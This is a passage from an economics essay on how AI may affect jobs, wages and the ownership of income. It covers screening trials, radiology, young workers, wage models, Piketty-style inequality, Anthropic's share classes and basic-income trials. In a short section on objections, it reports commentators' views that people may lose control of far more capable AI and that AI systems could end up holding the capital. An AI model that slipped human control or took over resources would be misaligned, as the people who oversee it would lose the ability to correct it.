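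The evidence on image analysis is fairly strong. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a trial that randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women in Sweden to the usual breast screening there, in which two radiologists read every scan, or to screening in which AI judged whether a scan needed one reader or two and marked suspicious areas. Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% with the usual screening, and it correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

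The trial mainly measured how many cancers doctors found between screenings, after an apparently clear scan. The rate was 1.55 per thousand women with AI and 1.76 without. This difference could easily be chance, but the result narrowly ruled out that AI was more than 20% worse. An earlier analysis of the trial found that AI cut radiologists' screen-reading work by 44%, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026). A radiologist still read every scan, so most of the saving came from second readings. A country that uses only one reader would have to let the machine clear some scans alone to save as much work.

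In *The Effect of AI on the Radiologist Workforce*, Langlotz (2025) divides a radiologist's job into tasks and estimates how much time AI would save on each. Radiologists spend about two-thirds of their time performing and interpreting scans, and the rest on tasks such as planning scans and talking to other doctors. Langlotz, a professor of radiology at Stanford, projects that AI will cut the hours needed by 33% within five years, with a range of 14% to 49%. He considers this the high end of what will happen, because hospitals adopt tools slowly. He used his own judgement where he found no published evidence.

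He still thinks job losses are unlikely, because the number of scans is growing faster than AI will save time. His central figures do not quite support this. If each scan takes a third less time, radiologists need about 50% more scans to fill the same hours. The number of cross-sectional scans, such as CT and MRI, nearly doubled over the past decade, or grew about 41% every five years. At that rate, total hours would fall by about 5%. Few people would probably notice, since most areas are short of radiologists, but scanning would have to keep growing for as long as the machines keep improving to prevent job losses.

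Rules protect radiologists as well. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor makes the final reading, and it is unclear who would be responsible if a machine working alone missed a tumour. Hospitals seem to be buying AI to cope with the shortage rather than to replace staff, according to Imaging Technology News' *MedScout Releases '27 Radiology Market Outlook* (2026), a summary of a company's market report. The report also found that how widely a tool spreads depends on whether insurers pay for it. Congress could change the Medicare rule, and the people who pay for scans would have a reason to ask it to.

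### Lawyers, accountants and new graduates

The best evidence on lawyers and accountants comes from Denmark. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 workers in eleven occupations that chatbots could easily affect, including law, accounting and software development. They linked the answers to official pay and hours records up to December 2024 and compared chatbot users with similar non-users. The average effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and they could rule out anything larger than 2%. They found no significant effect in any of the occupations.

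People's work did change. Most chatbot users (85%) said they spent the time they saved on other tasks at work. In workplaces that promoted chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output. Humlum and Vestergaard think work changes well before pay does. Their data also predate the coding agents that doubled output at the software company, so the data are weak evidence about 2026.

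*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP payroll data on 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month and ranks occupations by how much of the work language models could do or speed up. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the rest. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations therefore fell by 19% relative to the rest, which is the paper's headline figure. The gap was 15% a year earlier. There is no comparable gap among experienced workers.

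The gap comes from employers hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is largest in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them. Employment is flat or rising in jobs where they mostly use it to help them work. The gap remains when technology firms and computing jobs are excluded, so it is not limited to programmers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge more easily than knowledge gained from experience, and new graduates have mostly textbook knowledge.

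They do not claim that AI caused the gap. Exposed occupations tend to employ graduates, who may be struggling for other reasons. The gap for young workers between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations is about 18 percentage points, but it falls to 9 and is only weakly significant after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap than ADP's data.

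Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline among young Danes in exposed occupations, but it did not come from firms that had adopted chatbots. This is evidence against AI as the cause, but it is not conclusive. Firms without chatbots might hire fewer beginners because they expect to need fewer, or because they are losing business to firms that use chatbots, and comparing the two kinds of firm would miss both effects.

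Tenure should make newcomers bear most of the losses from AI in mathematics. Newcomers also seem to be bearing the losses at American companies, even though these companies can dismiss people fairly easily. If AI is causing those losses, other workers resemble mathematicians in this respect.

### The American economy in late 2026

The national figures look much less alarming. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, though employers had almost stopped adding jobs and payrolls fell by 6,000 (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026 (Fortune, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, December 2026). That is about 5,000 a month in an economy of about 160 million jobs. Goldman also estimates that building data centres has added 319,000 construction jobs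 above the usual trend.

Layoff counts are a poor measure of AI's effect on jobs. A company may blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or cut jobs because of AI without saying so. More importantly, layoff counts miss graduates who were never hired, and payroll data suggest that most of the change has come from reduced hiring of graduates.

Students have reacted more strongly than employers. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026, while total undergraduate enrolment rose slightly (*Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs*, Business Standard, October 2026). Over two years, undergraduate programmes in the field lost 18% of their students and graduate programmes lost 27%. Visa trouble probably explains part of the graduate decline, since many of those students come from abroad, but it cannot explain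 much of the undergraduate decline.

Students are leaving computing even though the best evidence on programmers shows rising output and no collapse in jobs. They may be right about the job market in 2030, or they may be reacting to forecasts. Either way, universities will produce fewer programmers, and employers who still need experienced ones in the 2030s could run short.

### First case or odd one out

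On one view, mathematics is the first case of a general change. The same kind of model proves theorems, writes code and translates subtitles, and it learned all three mostly from text. On this view, easy checking only affects which kinds of work change first. Where no program can check the answers, AI companies can pay experts to do so, as they already pay professors to help train models in mathematics. Legal work is worth far more to these companies than mathematics, so they have more reason to pay lawyers.

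Mathematics may instead be an exception because its results are so easy to check. Someone who relies on a contract that no lawyer has read bears the loss if it is wrong, and no software can check a contract the way Lean checks a proof. Programming gives this view some support. Tests do part of the checking, but people still review and release the software, and a 180% rise in coding activity led to only a 30% rise in releases.

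Neither reading fits translators well. Their work has no mechanical check, yet they lost jobs and pay to machines that made plenty of mistakes, because many customers didn't mind. Radiologists have gained jobs and pay while machines became very good at their central task. Neither outcome depended mainly on how easily anyone could check the answers.

The harm a mistake does to the buyer, and how much more people buy when the price falls, seem to matter more. A bad subtitle does a viewer little harm, and demand for translation did not grow enough to make up for lower prices. A missed tumour can kill a patient, and doctors keep ordering more scans. Lawyers probably resemble radiologists in court cases and translators in routine paperwork, where a client may accept a contract that is good enough. So mathematics is a reasonable guide to what machines will be able to do with text, perhaps with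 a delay of some years where checking is expensive, but a poor guide to which workers will lose their jobs.

Christoph Herpfer, an economist at the University of Virginia, drew a reassuring lesson from radiology and accounting in an interview with Quiroz-Gutierrez. Accountants moved into advisory work when spreadsheets took over their arithmetic, and he says doctors will spend more time on their other tasks when machines read their scans. But he says the job will last only "until AI is fully able to do the entirety of all the tasks".

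## What happens to wages when machines can do the work

A machine that takes over part of a job can raise or lower demand for the people who do the rest. Radiologists gained work while translators lost it, largely because demand for scans grew much faster than demand for translation. If a machine can do the whole job, a worker's pay depends mainly on what the machine costs to run.

### When a machine does half the job

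Suppose mathematicians spend half their time proving theorems and the other half choosing questions, writing and explaining. A machine then takes over all the proving at no cost, so each result takes half as much human labour. If wages stay the same and labour is the only cost, the price of a result also halves.

The effect on jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If the elasticity is 0.5, a 1% fall in price raises the quantity people buy by about 0.5%. If it is 2, the same fall raises the quantity by about 2%. With a constant elasticity ε, halving the price multiplies the quantity by 2^ε. Since each result needs half the labour, employment changes by a factor of

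½ × 2^ε = 2^(ε − 1)

If machines halve both the labor needed for each result and its price, the effect on employment depends on the elasticity of demand. With an elasticity of 0.5, people buy 1.41 times as many results, and employment falls to 1.41 × ½, or about 71% of its old level. With an elasticity of 1, employment stays the same. With an elasticity of 2, people buy four times as many results, and employment doubles.

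Nobody knows the price elasticity of demand for theorems, because hardly anyone buys them individually. A university that spends a fixed sum on mathematicians whatever they produce behaves as if the elasticity were 1, since it gets twice the results from the same staff when their productivity doubles. One reason to expect a low elasticity is that a theorem stays proved, so extra demand has to come from new questions, as djbinder (2026) points out in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*.

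The same arithmetic applied to horses. A horse could pull about fifty times as much cargo on a canal as on a road, according to the essay *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, so a route that switched to canals needed about fifty times the traffic to keep as many horses busy. The essay does not establish whether traffic on those routes grew that much, but demand for horses across England held steady or rose.

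### When a machine does the whole job

OpenAI put the computing cost of its August results at about $2,000 each. Suppose a mathematician could produce a similar result in three months, which is generous, since people had failed on these problems for years. A buyer who doesn't care who does the work will pay the mathematician at most $2,000, or about $667 a month. The median American college mathematics teacher earns ten times that each month.

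The ceiling on pay falls as computing gets cheaper. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI, has fallen about 13-fold a year. After a year at that rate, the same result would cost $154, and the mathematician could charge about $51 a month. Nobody would work for that, so mathematicians would give up this work and look for something machines could not do as cheaply.

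The example understates the ceiling because the $2,000 leaves out failed searches. If each of the roughly 4,000 problems that OpenAI's model attempted in October cost $2,000, each of the 722 manuscripts cost about $11,100, and the ceiling rises to about $3,700 a month, a little over half the median teacher's pay. Famous problems such as Navier–Stokes cost far more, and Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn’t have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out that Alpöge has not disclosed how much computing the Riemann proof used. 钛媒体's *AI科研范式革命* (2026) mistakenly treats the $2,000 as the total for all ten August problems, which would make each cost $200.

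The 13-fold fall also applies to things AI can already do. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a given score falls about 75-fold a year at first and less than 5-fold a year two years later. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest models has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (2025), and settling an open problem usually requires one of those models. Nils Lehr, commenting on Roodman and Bye's article, adds that AI companies sell at a loss, so investors are subsidizing part of the fall. Another reader expects the cost of finished, trustworthy work to fall much more slowly, because someone has to rerun failures and check the output. That objection is weaker in mathematics than in law, since Lean does most of the checking.

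Compute may also become scarce. Computers searching for a proof can't design drugs at the same time, so the price of computing depends on what other customers would pay for it. That price would have to rise tenfold to bring the $667 ceiling up to the median teacher's pay. The ceiling doesn't apply to buyers who want a person, such as students who would rather learn from a human teacher.

### Comparative advantage and horses

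Scarce compute may also let people keep work that machines do better. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if it gives up less of something else to do that task than another producer would. A worker can be worse than a machine at everything and still have a comparative advantage in something.

The essay on horses compares a horse, which can plough one acre or haul 5 ton-miles of goods in a day, with a tractor, which can plough five acres or haul 50 ton-miles. The tractor is better at both. But each acre ploughed means 5 fewer ton-miles hauled if the horse does it and 10 fewer if the tractor does, so the horse has the comparative advantage in ploughing. A farmer who owns both and has three acres to plough should give the horse one of them, which frees the tractor to haul another 10 ton-miles.

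The horse is therefore worth whatever 10 ton-miles of haulage will earn. If this is less than the cost of feeding and stabling the horse, the farmer will get rid of it. Comparative advantage shows which work the horse should do if it works at all, but it doesn't guarantee that the work will cover those costs.

Matthew Barnett makes the same point about people in Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can replace people in every kind of work.) An employer can always create a job by offering a low enough wage, he says, so what matters is whether people could live on it. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

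Y = A·L^a·K^b

Suppose output is A·L^a·K^b, where L is labour, K is capital such as factories and roads, and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market the wage equals labour's marginal product, the extra output from one more worker, which here is a·A·L^(a−1)·K^b. Machines that can do any job add to L. If a is 0.6, and machines multiply L by ten while capital and technology stay the same, the wage falls to 10^(−0.4) times its old level, or about 40% of it.

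Capital and technology would not stay the same, and Barnett thinks faster invention could raise wages for many years. But investment cannot create more land, and he argues that physical limits will eventually slow invention. He guesses that wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. The formula shows why this could happen, but the dates are his judgement. He stresses that people could still live well on other income.

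Horses kept their jobs through the inventions that came before the petrol engine. The railway cut the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But trains needed horses to carry goods and passengers to and from stations, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901. The petrol engine, however, could eventually replace horses at nearly everything. In 1940 most American farms with working animals still had no tractor, but by 1960 the number of horses in the country had fallen 85% from its peak. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930, but cheaper feed did not prevent the decline. Most of the jobs left for horses, such as racing and pony rides, require a horse.

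The economist Wassily Leontief, who made the comparison between workers and horses famous, used it in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979) to criticise the usual measure of productivity, output per worker. As tractors replaced horses, the harvest per horse kept rising, although horses were becoming less worth keeping. By the same measure, he wrote, telephone operators would become infinitely productive on the day the company dismissed the last one. Theorems per mathematician could mislead in the same way.

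In an essay that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints, Wassily Leontief predicted that people's role in production was "bound to diminish" as the horse's had. Unemployment has so far not risen steadily, as he forecast it would. The US rate passed 10% in 1982, when he repeated the warning, and has generally been far lower since. Conversable Economist (2016) concludes that his 1982 essay identified some of the main issues about technology and jobs and missed others.

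The computers of 1982 turned out to affect workers more as railways affected horses than as tractors did. They took over some tasks and created others that only people could do. Whether AI replaces people as tractors replaced horses depends on how many tasks it leaves for them. Leontief himself noted that people, unlike horses, can vote.

### Whether harder tasks run out

Economists have since modeled what happens to wages as machines approach being able to do all work. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, divide work into small tasks and rank them by complexity, measured by the compute a machine needs for each. Adding up a column of figures needs little compute, while walking over uneven ground needs a lot. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain complexity, and that threshold rises exponentially over time. The economy needs all the tasks,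 and plenty of one cannot make up for a shortage of another.

Automating a task raises total output, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable and pushes wages up. It also makes the people who did that task compete for the others, which pushes wages down. The first effect is stronger initially, so wages rise at first and fall later.

Suppose, in their formula, that the economy has one unit of capital per worker and that each unit can replace one worker in any task machines can do. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, the wage rises as machines take over, peaks about 46% above where it began when they do about 29% of tasks, and returns to its starting level when they do half. After that, a worker earns the same as a unit of capital, and further automation changes nothing. With ten times as much capital and an elasticity of 0.2, the wage peaks at nearly seven times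 its starting level when machines do about 83% of tasks, then falls by about 85%, back to where it started.

So a wage "collapse" in this model is a return to what people earned without machines. That would still be a disaster for workers used to wages near the peak.

Capital also grows, because automation makes investment more profitable, and more capital raises wages as long as people still have tasks that machines cannot do. The outcome depends on whether such tasks run out and on how fast machines take them over. Korinek and Suh simulate four cases:

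| Scenario | Tasks left for people | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Always some; their share shrinks by 1% a year | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | None after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before the 20 years are over |
| Aggressive AGI | None after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Machines take many tasks quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

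The 5- and 20-year figures come from a 2023 estimate by Geoffrey Hinton, who had been wrong about radiologists. In the baseline scenario, wages collapse but output booms, eventually growing by 18% a year.

An endless supply of tasks does not guarantee rising wages. With the values in Korinek and Suh's simulations, wages grow fastest if the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 9% a year. If it shrinks by more than 18% a year, investment cannot keep up with automation, and wages collapse even though people always have something to do. Scarce natural resources can also hold wages down. When a fixed resource such as minerals has a 10% weight in production, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce.

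In the model, wages rise forever only if there is an endless supply of harder tasks *that people can do*, so the endless supply of mathematical questions that Terence Tao describes is not enough. Korinek and Suh justify the case where tasks run out by noting that the human brain has finite computing power.

Governments could also reserve tasks for people. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and give priests and judges as examples. In their model, these jobs can keep wages growing after machines can do everything, but only if they employ a large part of the workforce.

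### Work that growth depends on

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Restrepo, a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic, asks what people would earn once machines can do all work. Restrepo assumes that a finite amount of compute could replace a person in any kind of work, and that the world's stock of compute keeps growing without limit. Compute might still not be worth using on every task, since it has other uses.

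He divides work into two classes. The economy cannot keep growing without more and more *bottleneck* work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. His examples include defence, advancing science, and producing food and energy. *Supplementary* work is useful, but the economy can grow indefinitely while the amount of it stays fixed and its price stays bounded. His suggested examples are the arts, hospitality, design and possibly the work of academic economists.

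In his model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, though people may work alongside them. The number of people is roughly fixed while compute grows, so any bottleneck work done only by people would hold back everything else. Machines therefore have to do that work too, even though comparative advantage seems to suggest that people should specialise in some of it. The cost of the machines then sets the price of the work. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, a podcast about the paper, Benzell and Fradkin compare people in such an economy to ants, which humans might still find worth trading with.

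Nobody then earns more than the cost of the compute that would replace them. Applying this rule to one mathematical result gives the $667 ceiling. The rule also limits pay for supplementary work, because machines would take it over if people charged more. Fortune (2026) reported Restrepo's finding as most human work being too unimportant to automate. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because in the model people keep such work only while so many are available to do it that its pay stays low.

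The labour share, the part of national income paid as wages, falls towards zero. Let H be the compute it would take to replace everyone's work and Q the compute the economy actually has. The labour share can't be higher than

H / (Q + H)

Workers get at most half of all income when Q equals H, and at most a tenth when Q is nine times H. Their share can shrink without wages falling, because the rest of the economy grows while wages stay the same.

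By Restrepo's own figures, this could take a while. He puts the peak capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations a second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together would match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. If replacing each of 8 billion people took as much capacity as a brain has, the world's computing capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold before the ceiling on the labour share fell to a half. Even if capacity doubled every year, that would take about 16 years. It could happen much sooner, because computers need far less computation than a brain for some work, such as arithmetic.

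### Better off than when?

Restrepo also argues that total wages would be higher than before AI. Suppose a small group of workers moved to a zone without AI and produced things the old way. Their output would be worth what they used to earn. If that were more than they could earn outside, the economy would gain by moving them there. In an efficient market no such gain remains, so wages outside must be at least as high as the old ones.

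The argument is sound if compute and labour are the only scarce resources, but it covers workers as a whole, so some could still lose. It also compares full automation with an economy that has no automation at all. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) object in *Discussion*, a commentary on the paper, that people already live with partial automation, and that going from there to full automation may not help workers. Korinek and Suh's model shows how this could happen. If today's wages are near the peak, full automation could leave them much lower than now, though no lower than in a world without automation.

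Wages could adjust gradually or suddenly. If compute is the main constraint, machines take over gradually as it becomes cheaper, and people have time to move to other work. If firms have plenty of compute and are waiting for better methods, they automate a task as soon as someone finds a way, and wages can drop suddenly. In that case, people whose tasks can't yet be automated earn large premiums until machines can do all their tasks, and then their pay drops too. Theorem proving in 2026 looks more like the sudden case, although the $15 million spent on Navier–Stokes shows that compute still limits what machines can do on the hardest problems.

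Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* does not project a full collapse in wages by 2030, even in its most extreme scenario. In that scenario, GDP is 32% higher by 2030, and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would have been without AI. Wages in other occupations grow faster than they would have without AI, as employment shifts towards them. Anthropic sells AI, so it has some interest in scenarios that do not look too frightening, but this scenario also leaves other work for people, which would by itself limit the fall in wages.

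### Where proving and understanding belong

Proving theorems seems to belong in both of Restrepo's classes. If physicists or engineers need a theorem, proving it is part of advancing science, so machines will eventually do it, and a mathematician who also does it will earn no more than the compute would cost. Aaronson would probably include even October's impractical results in this class, since he thinks mathematical progress eventually leads to progress in science and technology. A theorem that only forty specialists want is supplementary, because the economy can grow without it. In the model, mathematicians would still prove such theorems if they could do it cheaply enough. In practice, AI companies have spent compute on famous problems that almost nobody needed solved, perhaps because a famous theorem attracts investors.

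Human understanding of mathematics is harder to classify as bottleneck or supplementary work. If machines are safe only when people understand what they do, as Loh argues, then understanding is a bottleneck, though under Restrepo's assumptions machines could still do the supervising. If people want understanding for its own sake, it is supplementary, but no amount of compute can supply it, because a person does not understand something just because a machine does. This contradicts the assumption that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work, so the ceiling on pay no longer applies.

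Mathematicians' pay would then depend on how much people spend on human understanding as they get richer. Americans now spend roughly $12 a head each year on college mathematics teachers. If that stayed at $12 while incomes grew tenfold, mathematicians could keep today's salaries but would fall far behind everyone who owned compute. If Americans kept spending the same share of their income, the $12 would grow to $120, and mathematicians' pay could keep up with the economy, with human understanding acting as a bottleneck that machines cannot remove.

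### What the critics dispute

Thompson and colleagues question whether compute can replace people in every kind of work. Their example is sport, which people watch because the athletes are human. They also note that people spend a larger share of their money on health care, education and entertainment as they get richer. Restrepo instead assumes that doubling all work doubles its value to consumers. If the extra spending goes to human teachers and performers, the labour share could settle well above zero. But it could also go to machine-made entertainment, and we can't tell which from past spending, because human labour had no general substitute then.

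Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as Restrepo assumes. Microprocessor performance per dollar improved by about 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. They cite an estimate that, for many visual tasks computers can already do, hiring people would still be cheaper for decades even if the cost of automation halved every year. But the cost of a given level of performance from language models has been falling by a factor of 13 each year, so the estimate is less reassuring for mathematicians and lawyers than for visual inspectors.

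They also question the assumption that workers are paid the value of what they add. If AI companies' shareholders become rich enough to control politics, they could pay workers less than that, and people would need a source of income besides work.

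## Who gets the income: concentrated ownership and basic income

If a university closes its mathematics department, the mathematicians can look for other work, and taxpayers can support those who find none. Most of those taxpayers live on wages. Income and payroll taxes bring in more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and most of that comes out of pay.

If wages fell in most occupations at once, people who lost their jobs would have few others to move to, and the government would have less money to help them. The economy could still be richer than today, because machines would produce more, but the income would go to the owners of the machines, land and firms.

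### How inequality could grow without limit

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more of their income and earn higher returns on it. Most economists thought he was wrong about the past. The economist Trammell and the podcaster Patel explain why in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay published in December 2025. In their example, a third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands. As the rich accumulate capital, each new piece earns less, while wages rise because workers have more to work with and so become more valuable. Capital's share of income in rich countries has stayed between 20% and 40%.

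Robots that need no workers would break this link. The millionth robot could be nearly as useful as the first, and nothing would push wages up, in which case Piketty would be right about the future.

Incomes would first become about as unequal as ownership. Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. Trammell and Patel expect incomes to become more unequal than wealth is now, because poorer people mostly own assets that would not gain value. Homes make up about half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans, and a cheap house adds nothing to an economy of robot factories. Shares, which would gain value, are owned more unequally, with a Gini coefficient of over 0.9. Even if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return,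 the Gini coefficient for income might settle at about 0.95. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

For inequality to keep growing after that, four things have to hold:

1. Machines replace labour so well that adding more of them does not push wages up.
2. Some owners keep saving more, or earning higher returns, than others.
3. No war, confiscation or extravagant heir breaks up the largest fortunes.
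4. Governments redistribute little.

Small differences in saving are enough to concentrate wealth. Suppose two families both earn 20% a year on their capital. One saves 90% of that income, so its fortune grows by 18% a year. The other saves half, so its fortune grows by 10%. The ratio between their fortunes doubles about every ten years and grows about 1,100-fold in a century. Today the second family could also earn wages, which would rise as the first family invested.

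The rich also have access to better investments. Private firms, whose shares small savers mostly cannot buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. If equipment no longer needed workers, poor countries would lose a way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster than rich countries, on average, by giving their underused workers modern equipment.

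### Objections to the scenario

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, doubts that labour's share of income would fall to zero. For that to happen, either machines would have to replace people perfectly at everything, or capital would have to grow for ever. Capital grows only while a new machine earns enough to cover its loss of value and give savers a return. AI hardware may lose 30% of its value a year, mostly because better hardware arrives each year. If savers want another 3%, machines must earn 33% a year, however many already exist. If they earn less, capital stops growing, perhaps when its share of income is 70% or 80%.

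The hurdle is probably lower than 33% suggests, because the rapid fall in the price of computing power that makes old hardware lose value also makes it cheaper to accumulate more. Even if capital's share of income stopped at 80%, workers' share would have fallen from about 60% to 20%, and total output would have to triple for them to earn what they do now.

Albrecht's second objection is to the remedy Trammell and Patel propose, a worldwide tax on capital that rises with wealth. Savers who insist on a certain return after tax will save less, so firms will have fewer machines and workers will earn less. This is a serious problem while machines still raise the pay of the people who use them, but it matters less once they don't. In either case, the objection leaves out what the government does with the revenue, which could more than make up for the lost wages. Trammell and Patel concede that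 their tax would slow growth more than a capital tax does today.

A more radical objection is that people might not remain the owners. Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that the essay's conclusion follows from its premises, but argues that it also depends on several unstated ones, including that people will keep control of AI systems far more capable than themselves and that courts will enforce property rights over fortunes of any size. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, who compares such expectations to writing "I OWN YOU" on a card in crayon and waving it at the sea. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on the essay, expects AI systems to end up with the capital because they will know more about what is worth owning.

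Mowshowitz also asks why inequality would matter if everyone were rich. He would happily accept a thousand times what he has now while other people owned galaxies, but Patel thinks such gaps would be hard to justify. Mowshowitz does take seriously the worry that wealth turns into power.

### Who owns American capital

In the first quarter of 2026, the poorer half of American households held 1.1% of the shares and mutual funds that households own, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026). The next 40% held 11.6%, down from 14.2% in 2011, according to its companion table. That leaves about 87% for the richest tenth. *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead of 4 in 5* (Liverance, 2026) gives 88%, but notes that this excludes stocks in retirement accounts, which are probably spread somewhat more widely.

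Total wealth is slightly less concentrated. The richest 1% hold 32.5% of U.S. household wealth, the largest share since records began in 1989, and the poorer half hold 2.3% (Beren, 2026, *The Top 1% Now Hold 32.5% of U.S. Household Wealth*). The fortunes of the richest 0.1% have more than doubled since 2019, while those of the rest of the top 1% have grown by 68% (Osmonbekov, 2026, *The new K-shaped economy splits the rich from the ultra-rich*).

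American national income is roughly $27 trillion a year, and the country has about 270 million adults. If all of that income went to owners in proportion to their shareholdings, with no wages and no taxes, an adult in the poorer half would receive about $2,200 a year and one in the top tenth about $870,000. No economist expects exactly this, but the calculation shows how little most people would have to live on if they relied on the shares they own now.

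### Income and control at Anthropic

Owning a share of a company's profits does not always bring a say in what the company does. Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026 and completed the sale on 20 November at $83 a share, as Anthropic (2026) announced. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes several classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | Claim on profits | Votes |
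|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and others | Yes | 49.9% of the general vote |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects a majority of the board |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

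A trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the general vote elects three, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. Amazon owns 14.6% of the company and Google owns 13.4%, but neither has general votes. The trustees are meant to have no financial interest in the company. But the founders and employees together can overrule them, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

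Each of Anthropic's seven founders has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each holding at about 240 million shares, worth about $20 billion at the offer price. The seven together own about a tenth of the company. If they keep their pledges, they will own about 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote. They lose that majority only if the number of them in the founders' company stays below three for 90 days.

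The pledges would move more than $100 billion to causes that the founders choose. Anthropic has also put 846.8 million shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund. At $83 each, these are worth about $70 billion, enough for a single payment of about $260 to every American adult. So even a gift this large from one of the most valuable AI companies would do little to replace wages, though the shares could become worth much more if AI took over most work.

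Companies often separate votes from profits. Lichtenberg reports that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. A worker whose pension fund buys shares with few votes gets some of the income but almost no influence.

### What $1,000 a month would cost

A basic income would give people money whether or not they own anything. Andrew Yang proposed $1,000 a month for Americans when he sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020, as the Center for Retirement Research's *Imagining the End of The Age of Labor* recalls. For 270 million adults the sum is

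270 million × $12,000 = $3.24 trillion a year

That is about 12% of national income, or 10% of gross domestic product, which also counts the cost of replacing worn-out buildings and machines. It is more than three-fifths of what the federal government now collects in a year.

The net burden is smaller than the total because most people would both pay for the basic income and receive it. Suppose a flat tax of 12% on all income funded it. National income is $100,000 per adult, so an adult with that income would pay $12,000 and receive $12,000. Someone with $40,000 would pay $4,800 and gain $7,200 overall. Someone with $500,000 would lose $48,000 overall. The government could also save money by replacing some existing benefits, but people who now receive more than $1,000 a month from them would be worse off.

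But $12,000 does not replace a wage. The official poverty line for a single American was $15,650 in 2025, and a typical full-time worker earns about $60,000 a year. Paying every adult $60,000 would take 60% of national income.

Growth would make a basic income easier to pay for. If national income doubled and prices did not change, a 12% tax would provide $2,000 a month. In Korinek and Suh's baseline scenario, output eventually doubles about every four years. But the tax would have to come from the owners of capital, since few people would have wages to tax.

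### What the trials found

OpenResearch, a non-profit laboratory that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, helped to fund, ran the largest American trial of unconditional payments. It gave $1,000 a month for three years to 1,000 people chosen at random, and $50 a month to a comparison group of 2,000. All were aged 21 to 40, lived in Texas or Illinois and had low to middling household incomes. The economist Eva Vivalt and her colleagues reported in 2024 that recipients of the larger payment worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group, and the share working or looking for work was 2 percentage points lower. Apart from the payments, their incomes were about $1,500 a year lower, a drop equal to roughly an eighth of the payments. They spent most of the extra time on leisure, and their jobs did not get noticeably better.

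In Germany, the association Mein Grundeinkommen and researchers at the economics institute DIW Berlin ran the Pilotprojekt Grundeinkommen. From 2021 to 2024 they paid 122 people €1,200 a month and compared them with about 1,580 people who did not get the payments. All participants lived alone, were 21 to 40 years old and had middle incomes. Both groups worked about 40 hours a week, but the recipients saved more and reported being more satisfied with their lives.

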